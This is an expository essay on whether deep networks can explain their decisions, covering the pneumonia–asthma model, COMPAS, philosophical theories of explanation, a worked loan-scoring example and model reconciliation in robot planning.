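# Can a deep network explain its own decisions?

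## The demand that a network explain itself

A deep network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks sort photographs, estimate patients' risks and, in the form of language models, write text and computer code. People who have to act on a network's output, or live with its consequences, often want to know why the network produced it, and the research field of explainable AI developed in response. Users can also ask a language model directly for its reasons, and it will reply fluently, but its explanation may not be accurate.

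### What happens inside

The basic unit of a network, a neuron, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the total through a simple fixed function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons stand in layers, each layer takes the activations of the layer below as its input, and a network with many layers between input and output counts as deep. Training sets the weights. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, nudges every weight in whatever direction shrinks the error, and goes on to the next example. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, while the activations are new for every input. Even an old network has a great many weights: AlexNet, an image classifier that can tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian,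 has over 60 million, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*

If a bank's network turns down a loan, its engineers can print every weight and activation that went into the refusal, but they will not find a line of code with the reason in it. The code consists of instructions to multiply, add and pass the result on, and those instructions are the same whether or not the applicant gets the loan. For more than fifty years, most researchers thought that AI had to work like logic, deriving conclusions from premises by rules of inference, as PoliticsHome's *AI may soon outsmart humans* recounts. In a program of that sort, one can point to the rule that produced the conclusion.

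A language model is a deep network whose input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token in its vocabulary, it outputs the probability that this token comes next, given all the tokens so far. A surrounding program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. This loop produces everything the model writes, one token at a time, including the visible reasoning, or chain of thought, that many current models write before they answer. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

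When a user asks the model why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer. Human writing is full of reasons, so the model has learned from many examples what a reason looks like. But nothing in this process guarantees that the reason it gives is the one that produced the answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the decision, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Most of the trouble with explainable AI comes from methods that produce plausible explanations without ensuring that they are faithful.

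In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the COMPAS scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin objects to this inference because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS may still treat people unfairly, but a model that imitates its scores cannot establish which inputs it uses.

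Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, can mislead in the same way. Rudin shows two maps of the same photograph, one of the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other of the evidence that it contains a transverse flute, and they look nearly alike. A viewer who sees only the husky map will be reassured. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models, which had learned nothing that an explanation could correctly report.

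### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for wanting explanations comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, revisited in 2015. The project's aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

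The team was also testing a method that learns readable if-then rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules caught the doctors' attention: patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule correctly described the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that equated their low death rate with a low need for care would have recommended sending them home.

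The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern in the data, the networks had certainly found it too, though nobody ever read the rule off a network. They shelved the networks because they worried about faults they had not found. They knew several ways to repair the asthma fault, such as retraining without the asthma feature. But pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The team went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

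Accuracy figures could not reveal the error. The standard test uses patients the model has not seen, but these patients came from the same records as those it was trained on. The asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care and tended to survive, so correcting a model that rated them low-risk would, if anything, have lowered its score.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% had died. It adds up separate contributions:

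log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age or temperature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. With 46 features and ten pairs, the model has 56 pictures, which a doctor can go through one by one. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and, for two methods that are hard to read, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The asthma term was again negative, and a doctor could delete it or redraw it. The model also showed two effects that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, probably because such patients also get earlier or more intensive care. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain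 and heart disease as well. Nobody knew at the time, because the rules were read as a stand-in for the network, and the rule learner happened to produce none about either condition.

The readable model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but it did not show that intensive care was responsible for the pattern. People who knew the hospitals had to supply that explanation.

### One decision or the whole model

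Going through 56 pictures explains a whole model, but a doctor usually wants the reason for one patient's prediction. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had over 4,000 terms, too many to study in full, but they can be sorted by how much each adds to a single patient's risk. One patient had a predicted chance of return of 93%, against an average of about 9%. The top of that patient's list showed 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past twelve months. Large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug appeared further down, which suggested to the researchers an infection that was not clearing up and probable heart disease.

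A list like that can be perfectly faithful and still not reveal the model's worst fault, because the asthma term would appear only on asthmatic patients' lists. Conversely, someone who knows all of a model's general tendencies may not know which of them decided a particular case. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that the kind of data affects how well a user can judge a single explanation. If a method singles out a patient's glucose level, a clinician can consider whether that makes sense. But if it highlights a patch of a scan that looks to her like a kidney, she cannot tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the patch.

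### The case for judging by performance

Some of the most prominent people in the field have thought the demand misplaced. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, dismissed the need for explainable AI, and Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* endorsed his view. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, had made a similar case in Sydney in 2017, according to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. Norvig said that people decide first and produce an explanation when someone asks, and that the explanation may not be the true one. A second network, trained to explain the outputs of the first, might also give explanations that aren't true.

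This objection combines three claims: that people cannot explain their own decisions either, that a network's knowledge is an immense collection of numbers containing no short statement of reasons, and that regulators should therefore judge a system by how well it performs. Psychological research supports the first claim, and the number of weights is an obstacle to explanation, but neither point shows that measuring performance is enough.

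Norvig made a good argument for measuring a system's decisions. If a bank refuses a loan and cites insufficient collateral, the applicant cannot tell from that explanation whether collateral was the real reason or skin colour was. Someone who examines thousands of the bank's decisions can detect the bias. Norvig wanted to keep explanations and add other checks.

The most persuasive examples against requiring explanations come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a convincing theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic operations did as well. A good explanation can't replace a trial, and choosing a model that is easier to understand but misses more diagnoses means accepting harm to patients for the sake of understanding. *On the practical, ethical,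 and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews a debate in which opponents of compulsory explanation point out that clinicians also rely on magnetic resonance scans without being able to explain how the machine works.

Even in the asthma case, a defender of performance testing can say that the mistake was to test the model for one question and use it for another. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) grants that the unrepaired model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. It goes wrong only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets the care.

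That reply is correct but incomplete. Somebody has to notice that there are two questions, and in the 1990s people noticed because they could read the rule. Without it, the performance test that would have caught the error is a trial in which the model decides admissions, and the evidence would have been asthmatic patients dying at home. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that validation and explanation complement each other. Developers can use explanations to throw out clinically implausible models before a trial begins, which matters when trials are slow and expensive. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals allow only trained specialists to operate radiography machines because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to recognise.

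### Readable models from the start

Rudin argues that in high-stakes uses people should seldom have to choose between accuracy and understanding. When data come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones. Her example is again from criminal justice, where COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS, which minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for every extra rule, produced a rival model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Using more factors also leaves more room for data-entry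 errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has only about a 27% chance of being free of errors.

Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box where a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task. Either rule seems a sensible answer to COMPAS. Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, challenged Norvig in much the same way, asking why we shouldn't use a second, more explainable model if it can predict what the first one will do.

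Nobody has yet written a readable model, such as a list of rules or a sum of 56 curves, that can draft a contract or repair a program as a large language model can. Rudin holds that designers can build some forms of readability into image networks without losing accuracy, but her strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful features. Her rule would also permit a black box where no readable model performs as well, and anyone who wants an explanation would then have to seek it from the deep network itself.

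Rudin doubts that this demand can be met. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box completely would be the black box, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere. This is a strong argument against a simplified copy of a whole model, but it is weaker against an account of a single decision, which can leave out nearly everything and still be true. For example, "the asthma entry lowered this patient's score" can be true without describing the rest of the model. Hatherley and colleagues go further and defend even approximate explanations as useful. In one study, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had saliency maps. Hatherley and colleagues concede that in other studies such teams performed worse with explanations than without them. Usefulness therefore needs testing case by case, and it does not show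 that an explanation is faithful to the model.

Suppose a network rates a woman with asthma and pneumonia as low-risk, and her doctor asks why. A good answer has to meet four requirements. First, whoever gives it, the network included, needs access to what actually moved the output. Second, the answer has to use concepts that the network and the doctor share. "Asthma" qualifies because somebody made it a column in a table, but an activation deep inside a language model need not correspond to any word the doctor knows. Third, the answer has to suit the person or body it is for. This doctor already believes that asthma is dangerous, so hearing that it lowered the score will baffle her unless she also learns whose survival the training records described. Fourth, the doctor needs some way to check the answer, perhaps by deleting the asthma entry and running the network again, because a merely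 plausible answer can be worded exactly like a faithful one.

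## What makes an answer an explanation

The doctor who asks why a network rated her asthmatic patient as low-risk could truthfully be told that the computer was working, that the patient has a temperature, or that the network multiplied thousands of pairs of numbers and added up the results. None of these replies would satisfy her, and philosophers of science have long tried to say what they lack.

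### Deduction from laws

For decades the leading view was that an explanation is an argument showing that the event had to happen. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the argument this form:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ; L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ; therefore E

Each C states a particular condition, each L states a general law, and E describes the event. E must follow logically from the premises, and the deduction must need at least one of the laws. The premises must be true, and it must be possible in principle to test them by observation or experiment.

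In Hempel and Oppenheim's first example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. The drop and the rise both follow from the laws of heat, the thermometer's construction and its immersion in hot water. They concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure, and that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises could have been used to predict the event.

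A printout of a network's weights and activations meets this standard. It shows how the risk score follows deductively from the network's fixed arithmetic (the law) and one patient's record (the conditions), but it doesn't help the doctor understand the score.

The best-known counterexample to the deductive model involves a flagpole and its shadow. If the pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. Deducing s from h and θ explains the shadow's length. The same law also gives h = s × tan θ, so we can deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow. This second deduction meets all four of the model's requirements, as the first does, but nobody thinks the shadow is the reason the pole is so tall.

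David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) lists several valid arguments that fail to explain their conclusions. If the laws allow an effect to arise in only one way, the effect and the laws together entail the cause, even though the effect didn't produce it. A premise can also be irrelevant. If a man takes birth control pills, and no one who takes them becomes pregnant, it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Neither argument identifies what caused the fact it proves.

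### Too many causes

Lewis proposes that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. In his example of a car crash, the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less likely. Each of them has causes too, so the history also includes the driver's bad upbringing, the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother.

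Lewis thinks two people can agree about what happened in a crash even if one says the tyre caused it and the other says the drink did. They have picked out different parts of the same causal history, perhaps because one wants to know what to repair and the other whom to blame. Nobody could recite the whole history, so every explanation is partial. Information about what was not part of the history also counts. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when a statesman dropped dead, "just coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot. By the same reasoning, a lender who truthfully tells an applicant that her surname played no part in a refusal has partly explained the refusal.

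Lewis lists ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory. It may be false, or true but contain too little information. It may be a lucky guess by someone who had no good reason to believe it, which could happen when a language model gives a reason because people often give that reason. It may contain only what the listener already knows, cover a part of the causal history the listener doesn't care about, be disorganized, or leave an old misconception uncorrected. Lewis adds that the same faults can occur when telling someone about the trams of Melbourne. He thinks we need no special theory of what makes an explanation good, only a true account of causes and some attention to what the listener wants to know.

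### The question behind "why"

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, had already worked out how to describe what a listener wants to know. He defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a set of three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the fact in question. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which fixes the sort of reason the questioner wants. Context has to supply X and R, so the same words can express different questions. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this conductor and not that one, or why it warped when it could have kept its shape. Even with the contrast settled, the questioner may want the events that led to the warping, or the standing conditions that made it possible. Similarly, one good answer to "Why does the blood circulate?" is that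 the heart pumps it, and another is that circulation carries oxygen to the tissues.

An answer to a why-question has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where Pₖ is the fact to be explained, X is the set containing Pₖ and its alternatives, and A is the reason given. Anyone who gives this answer claims that Pₖ is true, that the alternatives are false, and that A is both true and relevant. The question does not arise if the person asking it is wrong about Pₖ or the alternatives. For example, if an applicant asks why a lender turned her down and not her neighbour, but the lender turned them both down, she needs a correction rather than an explanation.

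Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the event being explained over its rivals, and whether some other answer makes it irrelevant. Because the favouring is relative, a good answer may make the event less probable. In his example, an event and its nine rivals each have a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the event's probability to 0.090 but makes the rivals extremely unlikely, so the event is now far more probable than any of them. Hempel and Oppenheim would not have accepted this as an explanation, because nobody could have used it to predict the event.

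For irrelevance he borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A university admits a smaller share of women than of men, and it rejects Janet. It seems that her sex counted against her. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to the departments that reject most people. Once we know that Janet applied to history, learning that she is a woman does not change the probability that she was rejected:

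P(rejected | history, woman) = P(rejected | history)

Rudin makes a similar objection to ProPublica's analysis of the COMPAS scores, with age and criminal history in place of the department. Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining the three standards, and says he is less sure of them than of his analysis of the question.

### Finding the difference

Lewis also discusses questions of the form "why this rather than that?". He proposes that the answer should give a part of the actual event's causal history that would not have been part of the alternative's. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University had invited him. He also went because he likes to go where he has good friends, but that would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so it does not explain the choice.

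Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to this test. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford. Lipton proposes that a contrastive answer should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case where the event did not happen. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a brain disease that follows untreated syphilis, only if Jones did not have syphilis. A drought explains why India had a famine this year and not last year. It does not explain why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not. The explanation there may be that the Indian government had failed to store food.

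Temple's *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988) argues that adding a contrast does not change the meaning of a why-question. One might, for instance, answer the contrastive question by explaining why the event happened and then pointing out that it ruled out the alternative. Lipton replies that Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from becoming ill too. Even when the alternatives do exclude each other, the explanation varies with the contrast. If Johnson wins a race at high altitude, his victory rules out a win by either Christie or Williams. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who runs badly in thin air, but not why he beat Williams, who is as good at altitude as Johnson is.

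### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender uses this rule, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt

The lender approves any application that scores at least 1. An applicant asks why she was refused and has two comparisons in mind, one with her neighbour and one with herself a year ago.

| Case | Income | Missed payments | Debt | Score | Decision |
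|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | 40 | 1 | 20 | 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5 | Refuse |
| Neighbour | 40 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.06 = 1.04 | Approve |
| Applicant last year | 40 | 0 | 20 | 1.6 − 0 − 0.6 = 1.0 | Approve |

If the applicant asks why she was refused and her neighbour was not, the answer is her debt. Her missed payment was also a cause of the refusal, since without it she would have scored 1.0, but the neighbour had missed a payment too. If she asks why she was refused now and not last year, the answer is the missed payment, because her debt was the same last year. The two answers name different causes, and both are true of the same rule and the same decision. Lipton's test excludes the missed payment as an answer to the question about the neighbour. Lewis's test would accept it, because the applicant's missed payment could never have caused the neighbour's refusal.

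The deductive model gives no basis for choosing between the answers, because it counts the entire calculation as the explanation, whichever comparison the applicant has in mind. The flagpole problem also recurs here. Anyone can deduce from the score of 0.5, the income and the debt that the applicant missed exactly one payment, but the score does not explain why she missed it.

Her two questions compare her with actual cases. She might instead ask why the lender refused her rather than approving her, which compares the refusal with an imagined approval. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives each type of question its own formal definition. The imagined comparison is harder to deal with because there are many ways she might have succeeded. She would have reached the threshold with no missed payment, with a debt of about 3,300, or with an income of 52,500. Lipton thinks this vagueness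 is why people bring in a neighbour. The comparison then holds fixed whatever she and the neighbour share, even if she doesn't know what that is.

An applicant who wants to succeed next time may prefer the open question. Using their own example of a refused loan, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues point out in *Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019) that people want to know what they would have to change, and that some factors, such as ethnicity, are beyond their control. The paper's suggested change, earning another 1,000 a month, would bring this applicant to 0.98.

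Real comparisons are seldom so simple. Suppose a second neighbour has an income of 50, one missed payment and a debt of 10, and scores 1.2. The higher income alone would have raised the applicant's score to 0.9, and the lower debt alone would have raised it to 0.8, neither of which is enough. Lipton leaves open what a contrastive explanation should include when several differences work together. In this rule, we can at least attribute 0.4 of the difference in score to income and 0.3 to debt, because the terms add up. In a deep network, the effect of debt can depend on income and on everything else in the input, so there may be no single right way to divide the difference.

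Some contrastive questions have no answer. Lewis holds that we can explain a chance event by describing what led up to it, but we can't explain why chance produced one outcome rather than another, because the same history would have led up to either. Suppose a language model gives "big" and "large" the same probability as the next word, and the surrounding program draws "big". The earlier text explains why "big" was likely, but not why the program picked it over "large", because only the random draw decided between them.

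### Why the rule has those weights

Neither of the applicant's answers explains why the lender subtracts 0.03 for each thousand of debt, because they compare her application with her neighbour's and with her own from last year, and the lender used the same rule for all three. She could instead compare this lender with a second one whose rule is the same except that it ignores debt. The second lender would have given her a score of 1.1 and approved the loan. The two decisions differ only because of the weight on debt, so she can ask where that weight came from.

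Someone who can change any entry on the form and run the program again can learn everything the rule does, but not where its weights came from. One lender might have fitted the weights to thousands of old loans, while a manager at another made up the same weights. The two lenders would still make identical decisions about every applicant, real or imagined.

The rule's origin is still part of the causal history of the refusal, just as the driver's upbringing is part of the history of the crash. Explaining a trained rule would resemble explaining a law as Hempel and Oppenheim describe it. In their example, one explains Galileo's law of falling bodies by deriving it from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth. Here one would derive the weights from the old loans and the training procedure. Gilpin and colleagues found that methods for showing what information a network contains did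 not explain how the network had learned it.

Even a complete derivation would not answer the applicant's likely complaint. It would show that the old records led to 0.03, just as the hospital records led to a negative weight on asthma, but not that debt makes people default or that the lender is right to count it so heavily. An applicant who asks "Why does debt count for so much?" may want a justification, which an account of causes cannot provide by itself.

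### Which causes people choose

A contrast reduces the number of relevant causes but often leaves several. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that identifies arthropods and a user who asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. In Miller's simple table of features, spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings. The program could have listed all these differences, but a person would probably have mentioned only one.

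Miller thought that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, so he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and rarely expect more than one or two causes. Statistics alone do not satisfy them. "Many applicants like you fail to repay" will seem a poor reason to someone who wants to know why such applicants fail to repay. People also treat an explanation as part of a conversation and adjust it to what they think the other person already believes.

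John Stuart Mill thought people were capricious in calling one condition the cause and ignoring the rest. As Cheng and Novick (1991) recount, the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré replied that the choice is sensible and systematic, and that people tend to pick whatever is abnormal. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but oxygen is nearly always there, so people blame the spark. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they would blame the oxygen. If most of the lender's customers carry a debt of about 20,000 and hardly any miss a payment, "you missed a payment" is the natural reply even to an applicant who has not mentioned last year. According to *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), psychologists have found that people also prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones, recent causes to remote ones, and deliberate acts to unintended ones.

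Some of these habits mislead people. Weld and Bansal cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred an explanation with one cause to an explanation with two, even when the two causes together were more probable. In other research they cite, merely hearing an explanation for a claim made people think the claim was more likely to be true. A developer who chooses the explanations users like best will therefore tend to get plausible ones, and will need other evidence that they are faithful.

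### Whether this makes explanation subjective

If a good answer depends on who is asking, an explanation may seem to be whatever the questioner will accept. Kitcher and Salmon (1987) raised this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on the relevance relation R. Suppose the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the alternatives are the other days of that year, and R is the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions then counts as a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon argued that if R is unrestricted, any truth could explain any other.

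Van Fraassen uses a story about a tower to suggest that a shadow can explain the height of the thing that casts it. A guest complains that the tower's long shadow chills the terrace. His host says that he built the tower to a particular height in honour of Marie Antoinette, and that the height determines the shadow. A maid later tells the guest that the host had killed a woman he loved, and had vowed that at every sunset a shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that tall. But on the maid's account, the host's wish for a shadow fixed the height, and he had that wish before he built the tower. She tells the guest about a different cause, but the shadow is still not a cause of the tower.

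Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen by pointing to a limit he stated outside the formal definition. On his account, accepted science determines which factors are relevant at all, and the context then selects among those. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen can reject the Kennedy question just as Kitcher and Salmon would. Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated a problem with this defence. Van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it fits what people can observe. They argued that if he relies on theories to separate real relevance from sham, he must credit good theories with some objective merit beyond that fit. Lloyd and Anderson answer that, whatever their philosophy, people can tell which relations are objective only by consulting the best available theories.

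Lewis avoids the difficulty by starting from causes. An event's causal history is the same whoever asks about it, and the listener's question only selects a part of it. We can easily check this for the lender's rule by changing the applicant's star sign and running the program again. The score stays at 0.5, so no choice of comparison can make her star sign the reason for the refusal. The causes inside a deep network are just as objective, though much harder to find.

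The choice of comparison still determines which true causes an explanation reveals. Suppose the rule also took 0.04 off the score of everyone in the district where the applicant and her neighbour both lived. The neighbour would still get the loan, with a score of exactly 1.00, and debt would still be the true answer to "why me and not my neighbour?". The district would come up only if someone compared the applicant with a person who lived elsewhere, so a lender who chooses the comparison can hide a cause without saying anything false.

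## What an explainer must know about its listener

A lender can also fail to explain a refusal while trying to be helpful. Suppose it truthfully tells the applicant that her debt counted against her. If she paid off most of her debt last month and thinks she owes 2,000, the answer will make no sense until she learns that the lender's records still show 20,000. She may not know whether "debt" includes her student loan. If she is deciding whether to appeal, the answer doesn't tell her whether the lender made a mistake. Or debt may be one of forty factors in a letter so long that she stops reading before she reaches it. To avoid these failures, the lender has to know something about the applicant's beliefs, her vocabulary, her goal and how much information she can take in.

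The philosopher Paul Grice described cooperative conversation with four rules, which Weld and Bansal apply to explanations. Speakers should say only what they have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear and brief. An explainer can follow the rule about evidence without knowing anything about the listener, but it needs to know about the listener to judge what is needed, relevant or clear. In one of Weld and Bansal's examples, a program identifies a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Mentioning the blue colour helps someone who expected a chickadee, but someone who wonders why the program didn't see denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and beak. People often leave the comparison unspoken, so the program has to guess it from what it knows about them.

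Listeners also differ in their goals. Gilpin and colleagues separate "inside" explanations, which help developers find faults, from "outside" explanations, which tell everyone else why a decision was made and how it could have been different. They mention a cancer classifier that had learned to rely on the resolution of the scanner's camera. A developer told that high resolution raised the score will see at once that something is wrong with the training data, but a patient given the same true explanation could conclude that a sharper picture had revealed her tumour.

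### Correcting the listener's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, made the listener's beliefs part of the calculation. They study robots that plan. Such a robot has a model made up of its starting situation, its goal and the actions open to it, each with a cost, the conditions it requires and the effects it has. The robot searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A person who watches the robot has her own model of it, which may be wrong. The plan will puzzle her if it is the cheapest in the robot's model but not in hers:

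C(π, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ), but C(π, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ)

Here π is the plan, Mᴿ is the robot's model and Mᴴ is the person's. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan that would fail has infinite cost. Earlier programs justified a plan using only their own model, which Chakraborti and colleagues compare to a soliloquy. They propose that the robot correct the person's model until the plan has the lowest cost in that model too.

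One example is a robot called Fetch, which can topple over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the danger will think that tucking the arm wastes effort. A single correction, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked, is enough to change her mind.

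Her model has two other errors. She doesn't know that the robot must also lower its torso before it moves, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The robot could correct every error, but a long list would bury the one fact she needs. It could also correct only her beliefs about the actions in the plan, but she might then still think that some other plan was better. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define the best explanation as the smallest one that settles the matter:

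ℰ = the smallest set of changes to Mᴴ, each agreeing with Mᴿ, after which C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

M̂ is the person's model after the changes. A program can find ℰ by searching combinations of corrections, starting from what the person believes now. The group's later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), still defines an explanation as a model update that makes the robot's best plan also the best plan in the listener's model.

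The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot. If they later learn that Fetch must lower its torso before it moves, but still don't know that tucking the arm does this, the plan will seem bound to fail because it has no separate crouch. For people who will work with a robot for a long time, Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can overturn.

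### The refused loan again

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that model reconciliation does not depend on how the models are written down. We can therefore apply it to the lending rule, which calculates a score as 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt. The applicant had an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt of 20, so she scored 0.5 when she needed 1.

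An applicant who thinks that only income counts will work out a score of 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 and expect a loan. The lender's program tries true corrections until her model also yields a refusal:

- With no correction, she expects 1.6 and an approval.
- If she learns only about missed payments, she gets 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which is still an approval.
- If she learns only about debt, she gets 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, which just reaches the threshold.
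- If she learns about both, she gets 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5 and sees why the lender refused.

The smallest complete explanation for her therefore has two parts. Other applicants with the same record would need to hear something else.

| What the applicant believes | Score she expects | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| Only income counts | 1.6 | Missed payments and debt count too |
| Income and missed payments count | 1.1 | Debt counts too |
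| Income and debt count | 1.0 | Missed payments count too |
| All three count, and she owes 2,000 | 1.04 | The lender's records show a debt of 20,000 |

The applicant in the last row knows the rule perfectly, but either she or the lender is wrong about the facts. Once she hears the correction, she can check whether the records are out of date.

There may be more than one smallest explanation. Suppose the rule again includes the penalty of 0.04 for the applicant's district. If she starts out thinking that only income counts, she can reach a refusal by learning about missed payments and debt. She can also reach it by learning about debt and the district, since 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.96. Both explanations consist of two true corrections, and the method as defined does not rank one above the other. A lender would presumably rather talk about missed payments, while a regulator would want to hear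 about the district. *The Emerging Landscape* cites research in which users valued theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues make two large assumptions. They assume that the robot knows the listener's model, although they acknowledge that a robot would have to learn it. They also assume that the listener can plan as well as the robot, so she will recognise the best plan once her model is right. In the lending example, the second assumption means that the applicant can and will do the arithmetic.

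### How people used the corrections

To see whether people explain things this way, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two small studies about a robot in a damaged building. The robot knows which corridors rubble has blocked, but its human commander outside has an old map.

In one study, 22 people played the robot and explained twelve plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that each plan would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the smallest complete ones. People can evidently produce such explanations, but these participants did so mainly when asked to be brief. Participants were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.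 Some also compared the plan with particular alternatives or calculated the cost of each.

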